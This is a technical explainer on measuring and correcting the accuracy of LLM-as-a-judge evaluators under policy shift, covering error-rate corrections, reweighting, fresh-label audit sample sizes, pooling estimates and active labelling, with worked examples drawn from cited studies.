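The paper also compares the assumptions behind other corrections. The last column shows each correction's result in a setting from the paper's simulations, where the judge has 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, and 25% of the labelled answers and 50% of the new answers are correct.

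| Correction | What has to stay the same | Estimated share of correct answers (true share 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Add the average gap between label and verdict to the judge's pass rate | The average gap | 40% |
| Convert each verdict into a chance that the answer is correct | The chance that an answer is correct, given the verdict | 32% |
| Use sensitivity and specificity | The chance of each verdict, given the label | 50% |

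Importance weighting on the verdict alone relies on the same assumption as the conversion in the middle row. In this setting, it would estimate the judge's accuracy at 68%, but the true accuracy is 80%.

### Why neither assumption implies the other

Importance weighting on length requires the judge's accuracy at each length to stay the same. That holds in the original running example, but the judge's specificity still falls from 60% to 38%. The judge's error rates can therefore change even when its accuracy on each kind of text does not.

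When the share of long answers that are correct drops from a half to a sixth, the judge's error rates on them stay the same, but the chance that a long answer it passes is correct falls from 56% to 20%. By Bayes' rule, that chance depends on the share of correct answers as well as on the error rates.

Both assumptions can hold at once, for instance if the text determines the correct label and the judge's chance of error depends only on that label. They can also both fail, for example when specialists replace the raters. The judge's pass rate on the same kinds of text doesn't change in that case, so the correction with fixed error rates gives 69%, as length weights do.

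Landesberg and Narayan ran a test on 9,999 human preference pairs, with calibration sets selected by label. The correction based on error rates stayed within 0.007 of the true preference rate on average, while their own conversion of scores into predicted labels was off by up to 0.14. A conversion learned from data with few wins predicts too few wins on data where wins are more common.

This test suited the correction with fixed error rates, because choosing pairs by their label leaves those rates unchanged, while a new policy may change them. When the calibration and test sets had the same balance, score conversion was more accurate, with a typical error of 0.009 compared with 0.032. These are errors in estimated preference rates, not in judge accuracy.

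Error-rate corrections are often noisy. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives conditions under which methods that learn from the gap between labels and verdicts have strictly lower variance than these corrections. In one test in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, GPT-4.1's raw verdicts ranked six chatbots correctly in 86% of trials. Correcting the verdicts lowered this to 46% because the calibration set was small. With four times as many calibration labels, the correction helped.

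### One judge on two models' answers

A judge's error rates can differ greatly between two policies. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large judge answers that two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, gave to MMLU-Pro benchmark questions. The labels recorded whether an answer was correct, so they did not depend on human preferences.

Fiedler summarises the judge's quality with Youden's J, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. On biology questions, J was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. If half of each model's answers were correct, the judge's accuracy would be (1 + J)/2, or 55% on Gemma's answers and 69% on Qwen's.

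A correction that used the same error rates for both models did worse than no correction at all:

| Method | Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, biology | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.048 | |
| Raw verdicts | −0.127 | −0.173 to −0.079 |
| Shared error rates | −0.330 | −0.493 to −0.194 |
| Separate error rates for each model | −0.002 | −0.635 to +0.528 |

Gemma was about 5 points better, but the shared correction made it look 33 points worse, with an interval well away from zero. Using separate error rates removed this false confidence but left an interval too wide to be useful.

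The size of the error follows from the correction's formula. If the judge's true sensitivity and specificity on a model's answers differ from the shared values by Δsens and Δspec, the error in the model's estimated accuracy is

[θ × Δsens − (1 − θ) × Δspec] / J,

where θ is the model's true accuracy and J is calculated from the shared error rates. Suppose half of the answers are correct and the shared specificity is 10 points too high. The estimate is then 12.5 points too high if J is 0.4, and 50 points too high if J is 0.1. A judge that barely distinguishes right from wrong leaves the correction with almost nothing to divide by.

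Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference between them, before trusting a shared correction. The biology results would have failed this check. The mathematics results would have passed, since the interval for the difference in J included zero. Yet with the shared correction, Gemma still appeared 9 points worse, with an interval that excluded zero, when the two models were practically equal. The check is therefore more reliable for ruling out a shared correction than for approving one.

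On the biology questions, Gemma must have written more answers of the kinds that this judge gets wrong. The correct answer to each question is fixed and the judge is the same for both models, so apart from randomness in its verdicts, its chance of being right on a given question and answer can't depend on which model wrote the answer. Only the mix of answers has changed. But this changes the judge's error rates when we condition only on whether an answer is correct, and the shared correction is valid only if those rates are the same for both models.

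### Separating a changed mix from changed errors

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, show how to divide a fall in accuracy between these two causes. Their method was designed for prediction models in general and requires labels from both distributions. It compares the two sets of errors only over kinds of item that are reasonably common in both. For a judge, the shared mix gives each kind of text u a weight proportional to

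P0(u) × P1(u) / [P0(u) + P1(u)].

In the running example, this shared mix is 58% short answers and 42% long ones. If the judge's accuracy on long answers falls from 60% to 40%, the overall fall from 84% to 55% happens in three steps.

| Mix of answers | Labels | Judge accuracy | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy's | Old | 84.0% | |
| Shared | Old | 77.5% | 6.5 points |
| Shared | New | 69.2% | 8.3 points |
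| New policy's | New | 55.0% | 14.2 points |

The step from old to new labels measures the change in the judge's errors, because the mix stays the same. This step would have been zero if the judge's accuracy at each length had stayed the same. The other two steps measure changes in the mix.

The developer can estimate these figures on real text with the same kind of classifier used for the density ratio. Let q be the classifier's probability that an item came from the new policy. With equal numbers of outputs from each policy, an old item's weight is proportional to q and a new item's weight is proportional to 1 − q. Neither can exceed 1 before normalisation, so the weights remain stable where the usual ratio, q/(1 − q), becomes very large.

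The drawback of this stability is that the middle step doesn't measure the error in the reweighted estimate. On the new policy's own mix, the changed labels lower the judge's accuracy from 69% to 55%, a fall of 14 points. The middle step in the table is only 8.3 points because the shared mix has fewer long answers. The rest is counted in the last step, which uses the new labels. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the division between the two steps for the mix is somewhat arbitrary.

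The result also depends on the features that define a "kind" of text. With length as the only feature, the table is the same whether specialists have replaced the raters or smooth-sounding mistakes have become more common. Adding a feature that records those mistakes separates the two explanations:

| Cause of the lower accuracy on long answers | Old mix to shared mix | Old labels to new labels | Shared mix to new mix |
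|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists replaced the raters | 6.5 points | 8.3 points | 14.2 points |
| Mistakes became more common | 6.3 points | 0 points | 22.7 points |

Cai and colleagues give a similar example with census data. They trained a model on data from West Virginia to predict whether people had a job, without including education as a feature. Its accuracy was 70% there and 61% in Maryland, where people tend to be better educated. The method attributed much of the drop to a change in the relationship between the features and employment. When they added education and retrained the model on West Virginia's data, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. The apparent change in the relationship was largely due to the difference in education between the two states, which the first model didn't include.

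The label itself can be the feature, and the middle step then tests whether the judge's error rates have stayed the same. In the original running example, accuracy falls by 15 points and the labels for each length don't change. The middle step is 0 with length as the feature and 9.4 points with the label. Fiedler's results would show the same contrast between the label and the full text.

Choosing features that make the two policies look alike can hide the problem. Cai and colleagues examined an image classifier trained so that its internal features for old and new satellite images were hard to tell apart. Compared with an ordinary classifier, it lost less accuracy from changes in the mix of features, but more from changes in the error rate among images with the same features. It was no more accurate on the new images. A developer who drops features until the weights are nearly equal may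 likewise make the policies look alike without improving the estimate of judge accuracy.

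## Checking and replacing the estimate with fresh human labels

Human labels on a random sample of the new policy's outputs can reveal a change in preferences, which no analysis of old labels can detect. They also measure the judge's accuracy directly, so a developer has to decide whether the old labels are still worth using.

### The test and its sample sizes

The developer randomly samples the new policy's outputs on the prompts where the judge will be used, and has both the judge and people grade them. The observed accuracy is the share of outputs on which the judge and the people agree. The developer compares this with the accuracy predicted from the old labels.

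Suppose first that the prediction A is known exactly. To detect a gap of δ with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, the developer needs about

m = (1.96 + 0.84)² × A(1 − A) / δ²

fresh labels. The 1.96 sets the rate of false alarms and the 0.84 sets the 80% power. With A near 0.8, the formula gives about 500 labels for a gap of 5 points and 125 for a gap of 10.

| Fresh labels | Standard error | 95% interval | Smallest gap detected 80% of the time |
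|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.7 points | ± 11 points | 16 points |
| 125 | 3.6 points | ± 7 points | 10 points |
| 200 | 2.8 points | ± 5.5 points | 8 points |
| 500 | 1.8 points | ± 3.5 points | 5 points |
| 1,400 | 1.1 points | ± 2 points | 3 points |

A prediction from reweighted labels has its own error, which raises the number of fresh labels needed. If the prediction's standard error is 2.5 points, as in the running example, detecting a 10-point gap takes about 250 fresh labels instead of 125. Even with unlimited fresh labels, a check would detect a 5-point gap only about half the time, because that gap is twice the prediction's standard error.

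A small number of fresh labels can reveal a large error in the estimate. If the estimate from the old labels is 69% and the true accuracy is 55%, 100 fresh labels will reveal the difference about 84% of the time, assuming the 69% is exact. The test works whichever of the four causes lowered the accuracy on long answers, as long as the fresh labels come from the people whose agreement with the judge matters. For example, if specialists have replaced the original raters, the specialists must provide the fresh labels.

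The developer can mix some old audit outputs, unmarked, into the batch to distinguish a change in the raters from a change in the texts. If the judge now agrees with people on 40% of the old long answers instead of 60%, the raters' standard has changed. Neither comparison helps when the new policy's wrong answers persuade the raters, because the fresh labels will contain the same mistakes. Some labels then have to come from experts with more time, or from a direct test of correctness.

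The developer should also decide the number of labels in advance. In *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) simulated an evaluator who recomputed an ordinary 95% interval after every one of 3,000 episodes. Every interval contained the true value in only 53.5% of the runs. An evaluator who stops as soon as the result looks decisive will therefore often stop at a wrong result. They also tested a confidence sequence, an interval that stays valid however often someone checks it. It contained the true value at every check in 99.5% of the runs, but it was wider than the ordinary interval.

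### What a pass leaves open

Passing a test with few labels is weak evidence, because a test with 50 labels misses a 10-point gap more than half the time. Afrin and Shihab developed a formal test of whether a correction to a judge's confidence scores has failed on a new task. It detected failures only 13% of the time even with 1,024 labels, and they warn against treating the lack of a rejection as approval.

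A developer who wants positive evidence that the prediction is accurate can require the whole 90% interval for the observed accuracy to lie within 5 points of the prediction. If the prediction is exactly right, about 550 labels give an 80% chance of meeting this requirement. With a tolerance of 10 points, about 140 labels give the same chance.

Errors in different groups can also cancel. In the running example, the old labels predict 90% accuracy on short answers and 60% on long ones. If the true figures for the new policy are 76% and 66%, the overall accuracy is 0.30 × 0.76 + 0.70 × 0.66 = 69%, the same as predicted. The overall test can't detect these errors at any sample size, yet a developer who relies on the judge for short answers would expect 90% accuracy and get 76%.

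Comparing the groups separately helps, but each comparison has fewer labels. With a sample of 125, containing about 38 short answers and 87 long ones, comparing the groups separately would reveal the drop on short answers about three times in four and the rise on long answers about one time in five. Landesberg and Narayan suggest a similar check for their predictions of quality, dividing the responses into ten groups and checking the average error in each. Rare but serious mistakes need their own sample, since a mistake that occurs in 1% of outputs will probably appear only once or twice in a random 125.

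### The Arena audit

Landesberg and Narayan used such a test to check predictions of average quality instead of judge accuracy. They converted judge scores into predictions of GPT-5's grades, then tested for each policy whether the actual grades differed from the predictions on average. Because they ran four tests, they required a p-value below 0.0125 instead of 0.05. The conversion passed for three new policies and failed for the deliberately unhelpful one.

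When a policy fails, they recommend not reporting an absolute score for it. The unhelpful policy failed by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. Subtracting 0.31 would correct the average but leave the predictions for individual responses wrong, so they prefer to learn a new conversion from labels on the failing policy's responses.

A failure that large is easy to catch. Even if the errors had a standard deviation of 0.5, 50 labels would give a standard error of 0.07, and the gap would be more than four times that. The three policies that passed the audit probably had similar average grades. If so, their passes are less informative than they look, because a conversion that predicted nearly the same grade for every policy would also have passed.

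A separate test on programming problems shows how this can happen. GPT-4o mini estimated the probability that each program would pass its unit tests. Landesberg and Narayan calibrated these estimates on programs that GPT-4o wrote with a standard prompt, 87.4% of which passed.

| Policy | Programs that passed | Shortfall from GPT-4o's 87.4% | Overestimate by the calibrated scores |
|---|---|---|---|
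| GPT-4o, expert prompt | 87.2% | 0.2 points | Not significant |
| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 87.4% | None | Not significant |
| GPT-4o mini | 80.9% | 6.5 points | 6.5 points |
| Deliberately buggy policy | 56.0% | 31.4 points | 28.0 points |

Landesberg and Narayan attribute the error of 0.065 for GPT-4o mini to the model's judging its own outputs, and they advise against self-judging without an audit. The table also fits a simpler explanation, that the judge was too weak to detect when a policy was worse than GPT-4o. The two overestimates are about as large as the policies' shortfalls, as if the calibrated scores hardly reflected the difference. Landesberg and Narayan report a Youden's J of only 0.05 for code correctness, so the judge could barely distinguish working programs from broken ones. Such a judge would overrate any worse policy, including one from an unrelated model. Having a different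 model judge the same programs would help separate the two explanations.

They recommend 50 to 200 labels per policy for this kind of audit. For judge accuracy near 80%, the 95% interval is about ±11 points with 50 labels and ±5.5 points with 200. These sample sizes are enough to catch a collapse like the unhelpful policy's but not a moderate error. If the judge's scores explain little of the variation in which programs pass, 50 labels would detect the error of 0.065 about 21% of the time and 200 labels about 65% of the time.

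### How many fresh labels the old ones are worth

The effective sample size is the number of old labels times the fraction that remains effective after reweighting, and it measures how many fresh labels the old ones are worth. If that fraction is 0.5%, 5,000 old labels are worth 5,000 × 0.005 = 25 fresh ones. Using reweighting in place of fresh labels therefore makes sense only when the effective sample size exceeds the number of fresh labels the developer could afford. With full-text weights on ordinary chat responses, as in the Arena benchmark, fresh labels are the better choice on almost any labelling budget.

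The comparison can reverse when the weights use only a summary. In the original running example, weighting 1,000 old labels by length gives the same standard error as about 340 fresh labels. If length is all that matters, a developer who can collect only 100 fresh labels should use the weighted old ones.

However, the exchange rate accounts for noise but not bias. A bias of 5 points adds as much squared error as the noise in an estimate from 64 fresh labels, so a reweighted estimate with that bias is never more accurate than one from 64 fresh labels, no matter how large the audit set is. In the version with smooth-sounding mistakes, length weights have a bias of 14 points, and the 1,000 old labels give an estimate about as accurate as one from 12 fresh labels.

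Ameur and colleagues compared old and fresh labels in a partly simulated test, where they estimated AI agents' success rates rather than judge accuracy. They divided the agents' records into 48 groups by length, type of task and amount of tool use, and estimated the judge's error rates for each group from labels on other agents' records.

| Old labels | Share of the new agents' records with enough old labels of the same kind | Average error using old labels |
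|---|---|---|
| 600 | 21% | 0.188 |
| 1,200 | 42% | 0.158 |
| 2,400 | 64% | 0.119 |
| 4,800 | 81% | 0.077 |

When people instead labelled a random 12% of the new agents' records, the average error was between 0.018 and 0.020. With eight times as many old labels, the error was still about four times as large as with these new labels.

Afrin and Shihab found a similar advantage when they adjusted judges' confidence scores. An adjustment fitted to 24 labels from another task did harm in 34% of cases, compared with 9% for one fitted to 16 labels from the task itself. The second adjustment also had one parameter instead of two, so the comparison isn't entirely even.

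### Pooling old and fresh labels

A developer can also combine the two estimates, giving each a weight proportional to its effective number of labels. With 100 fresh labels and 25 effective old ones, the pooled estimate is 0.8 times the fresh accuracy plus 0.2 times the reweighted accuracy. If the reweighted estimate is unbiased, the pooled standard error is √(100/125) = 0.89 times the standard error from the fresh labels alone. At an accuracy of 80%, it falls from 4.0 to 3.6 percentage points.

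If the reweighted estimate has a bias of b, the pooled one has a bias of 0.2b. Pooling m fresh labels with e effective old ones reduces the mean squared error only if

b² < A(1 − A) × (1/m + 1/e).

Here the limit on the bias is about 9 points. The limit is lower when there are more old labels, because they get more weight. With the 340 old labels from the running example, pooling would cut the standard error from 4.6 to 2.2 points, but it would do more harm than good if the bias exceeded about 5 points.

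The right-hand side of the inequality is also the variance of the difference between the two estimates. A bias at the limit therefore equals one standard error of that difference, and a test at the 5% level would detect it only 17% of the time. A developer who pools the estimates whenever the test finds no significant difference will often include a harmful bias.

A safer option is a doubly robust estimate that trains its predictor on the old labels and uses the fresh ones for the correction, so it needs no density ratio. Outdated old labels make the predictions less useful, but they don't bias the result.

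The gain depends on the correlation ρ between the predictions and whether the judge was right. With plenty of unlabelled outputs, and the predictions scaled to minimise the estimate's variance, n fresh labels give the same precision as n/(1 − ρ²) labels used alone. In the running example, a model that uses only the answer's length has a ρ² of 0.09, so 100 fresh labels are equivalent to 110. In the version with smooth-sounding mistakes, a model that detects the mistakes has a ρ² of 0.39, so 100 labels are equivalent to about 164.

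### A limit on what an AI judge can save

Developers often want to know a judge's accuracy so that they can use its verdicts to measure a policy's quality. Fresh human labels already measure that quality, so the judge is useful only to the extent that it reduces the number of labels needed.

*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, ICLR 2025) proves a limit on this saving when estimating the share of a model's outputs that are good, rather than the judge's accuracy. The proof assumes a random sample of outputs with both a true label and a verdict, and many more outputs with only a verdict. No unbiased method that treats the labels and verdicts as a black box can then make each label worth more than 1/(1 − ρ²) labels used alone, where ρ is now the correlation between label and verdict.

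They then show that ρ² is at most one half if the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time but no more often than the model's outputs are good. The judge can then at best halve the number of labels needed. For example, suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly and the judge's verdicts are also right 80% of the time. In the most favourable case, the judge catches every wrong answer and also rejects a quarter of the correct ones. That gives a ρ² of 0.375, so 100 labels combined with the judge's verdicts give as precise an estimate as 160 labels alone.

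Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and MT-Bench, where experts compared chatbots' responses. With yes-or-no verdicts, the gain stayed below a factor of two, except when much stronger models judged Llama 2 7B on MMLU. Replacing the verdict with the judge's probability for each answer raised the gain somewhat, and it then just exceeded two for one model only slightly weaker than its judge. The models are old, but the theorem doesn't depend on which models are used.

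A high agreement rate does not guarantee that the verdicts save any labels. Dorner and colleagues show that they can save none at any rate from 50% up to, but not including, 100%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends looking at ρ² instead. In its simulations, worthwhile gains began at a ρ² of about 0.4, where each label was worth roughly 1.5 labels without the verdicts.

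The limit is looser when judging is easier than doing the task. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, each label can be worth up to four labels used without the judge. The proof should also apply to measuring judge accuracy, because it only requires the label and the verdict to be yes-or-no quantities. The label would then be whether the judge was right, and the verdict would be another model's prediction of that. If those predictions are right at least half the time, but no more often than the judge is right, they can at most halve the number of fresh labels needed to measure the judge's accuracy.

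Even a modest saving is better than the false precision of reused error rates. On the biology questions where shared error rates made Gemma look 33 points worse than Qwen, Fiedler also tried a correction called PPI++ with labels from each model's own answers. It put Gemma 15 points ahead, with a 95% interval of 6 to 24. Gemma's true lead was 5 points, so the estimate had the right direction, but the interval narrowly missed the true value.

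### Labelling the outputs that the old policy never wrote

Dorner and colleagues' limit assumes that the evaluator labels a random sample. A developer can do better by using the density ratio to choose which outputs to label. The old labels provide the least information about new outputs that have larger weights than anything in the audit set, or that a classifier assigns to the new policy with near certainty.

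In the earlier example, one kind of answer makes up one in 10,000 of the old policy's outputs and 20% of the new policy's. Suppose the judge is right on 50% of these answers and 80% of the rest, so its overall accuracy on the new policy's outputs is 74%. A random sample of 100 fresh labels has a standard error of 4.4 points. If the developer instead uses all 100 on the first kind and 1,000 old labels for the rest, the standard error is 1.4 points, as good as about 950 random fresh labels. But the developer then has no fresh labels to check the old ones against for the other 80% of outputs.

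A compromise is to label every kind of output at a known rate, set higher where overlap is poor. Out of 1,000 new outputs, the developer might label half of the 200 rare ones and a twentieth of the other 800. The judge would be right on about 50 of the 100 rare answers and 32 of the 40 others, for a raw agreement rate of 82/140 = 59%. As with any unevenly labelled audit set, the developer would then divide each label by its labelling rate. Each rare answer counts as 2 and each other answer as 20, so the estimate becomes (50 × 2 + 32 × 20)/1,000 = 74%.

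Ameur and colleagues require a minimum labelling rate for every kind of output, which limits the largest weight. With a minimum of 5%, for instance, no label can have a weight above 20.

Used alone, those 140 labels have a standard error of about 5.2 points, compared with 3.7 for 140 random ones, because only 40 of them represent 80% of the outputs. Targeting helps because the old labels already cover the common answers. The 40 fresh labels on those answers are mainly for checking that the old ones are still valid.

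Without useful old labels, the best rule is to label each kind of output at a rate proportional to the standard deviation of its labels, which is largest where the judge is right about half the time. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, similarly recommends collecting more human ratings where the AI ratings predict them poorly. The gain over a uniform rate can be small. In a simulation by Ameur and colleagues, the uniform rate gave a variance only 7.7% above the optimum. The evaluator also has to estimate the standard deviations by first labelling a random sample of outputs, and with 20,000 episodes this two-round method did no better than the uniform rate.

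Some methods choose outputs one at a time, using the labels collected so far. Each choice changes the remaining outputs' chances of being selected, so dividing by a fixed probability is no longer correct. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) corrects for this with LURE, which adjusts each label's weight for the order in which it was selected. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) combines LURE with a model's predictions and derives confidence intervals. These intervals reached the intended coverage with substantially fewer labels than existing methods needed, but the experiments used tabular data and images, not text.
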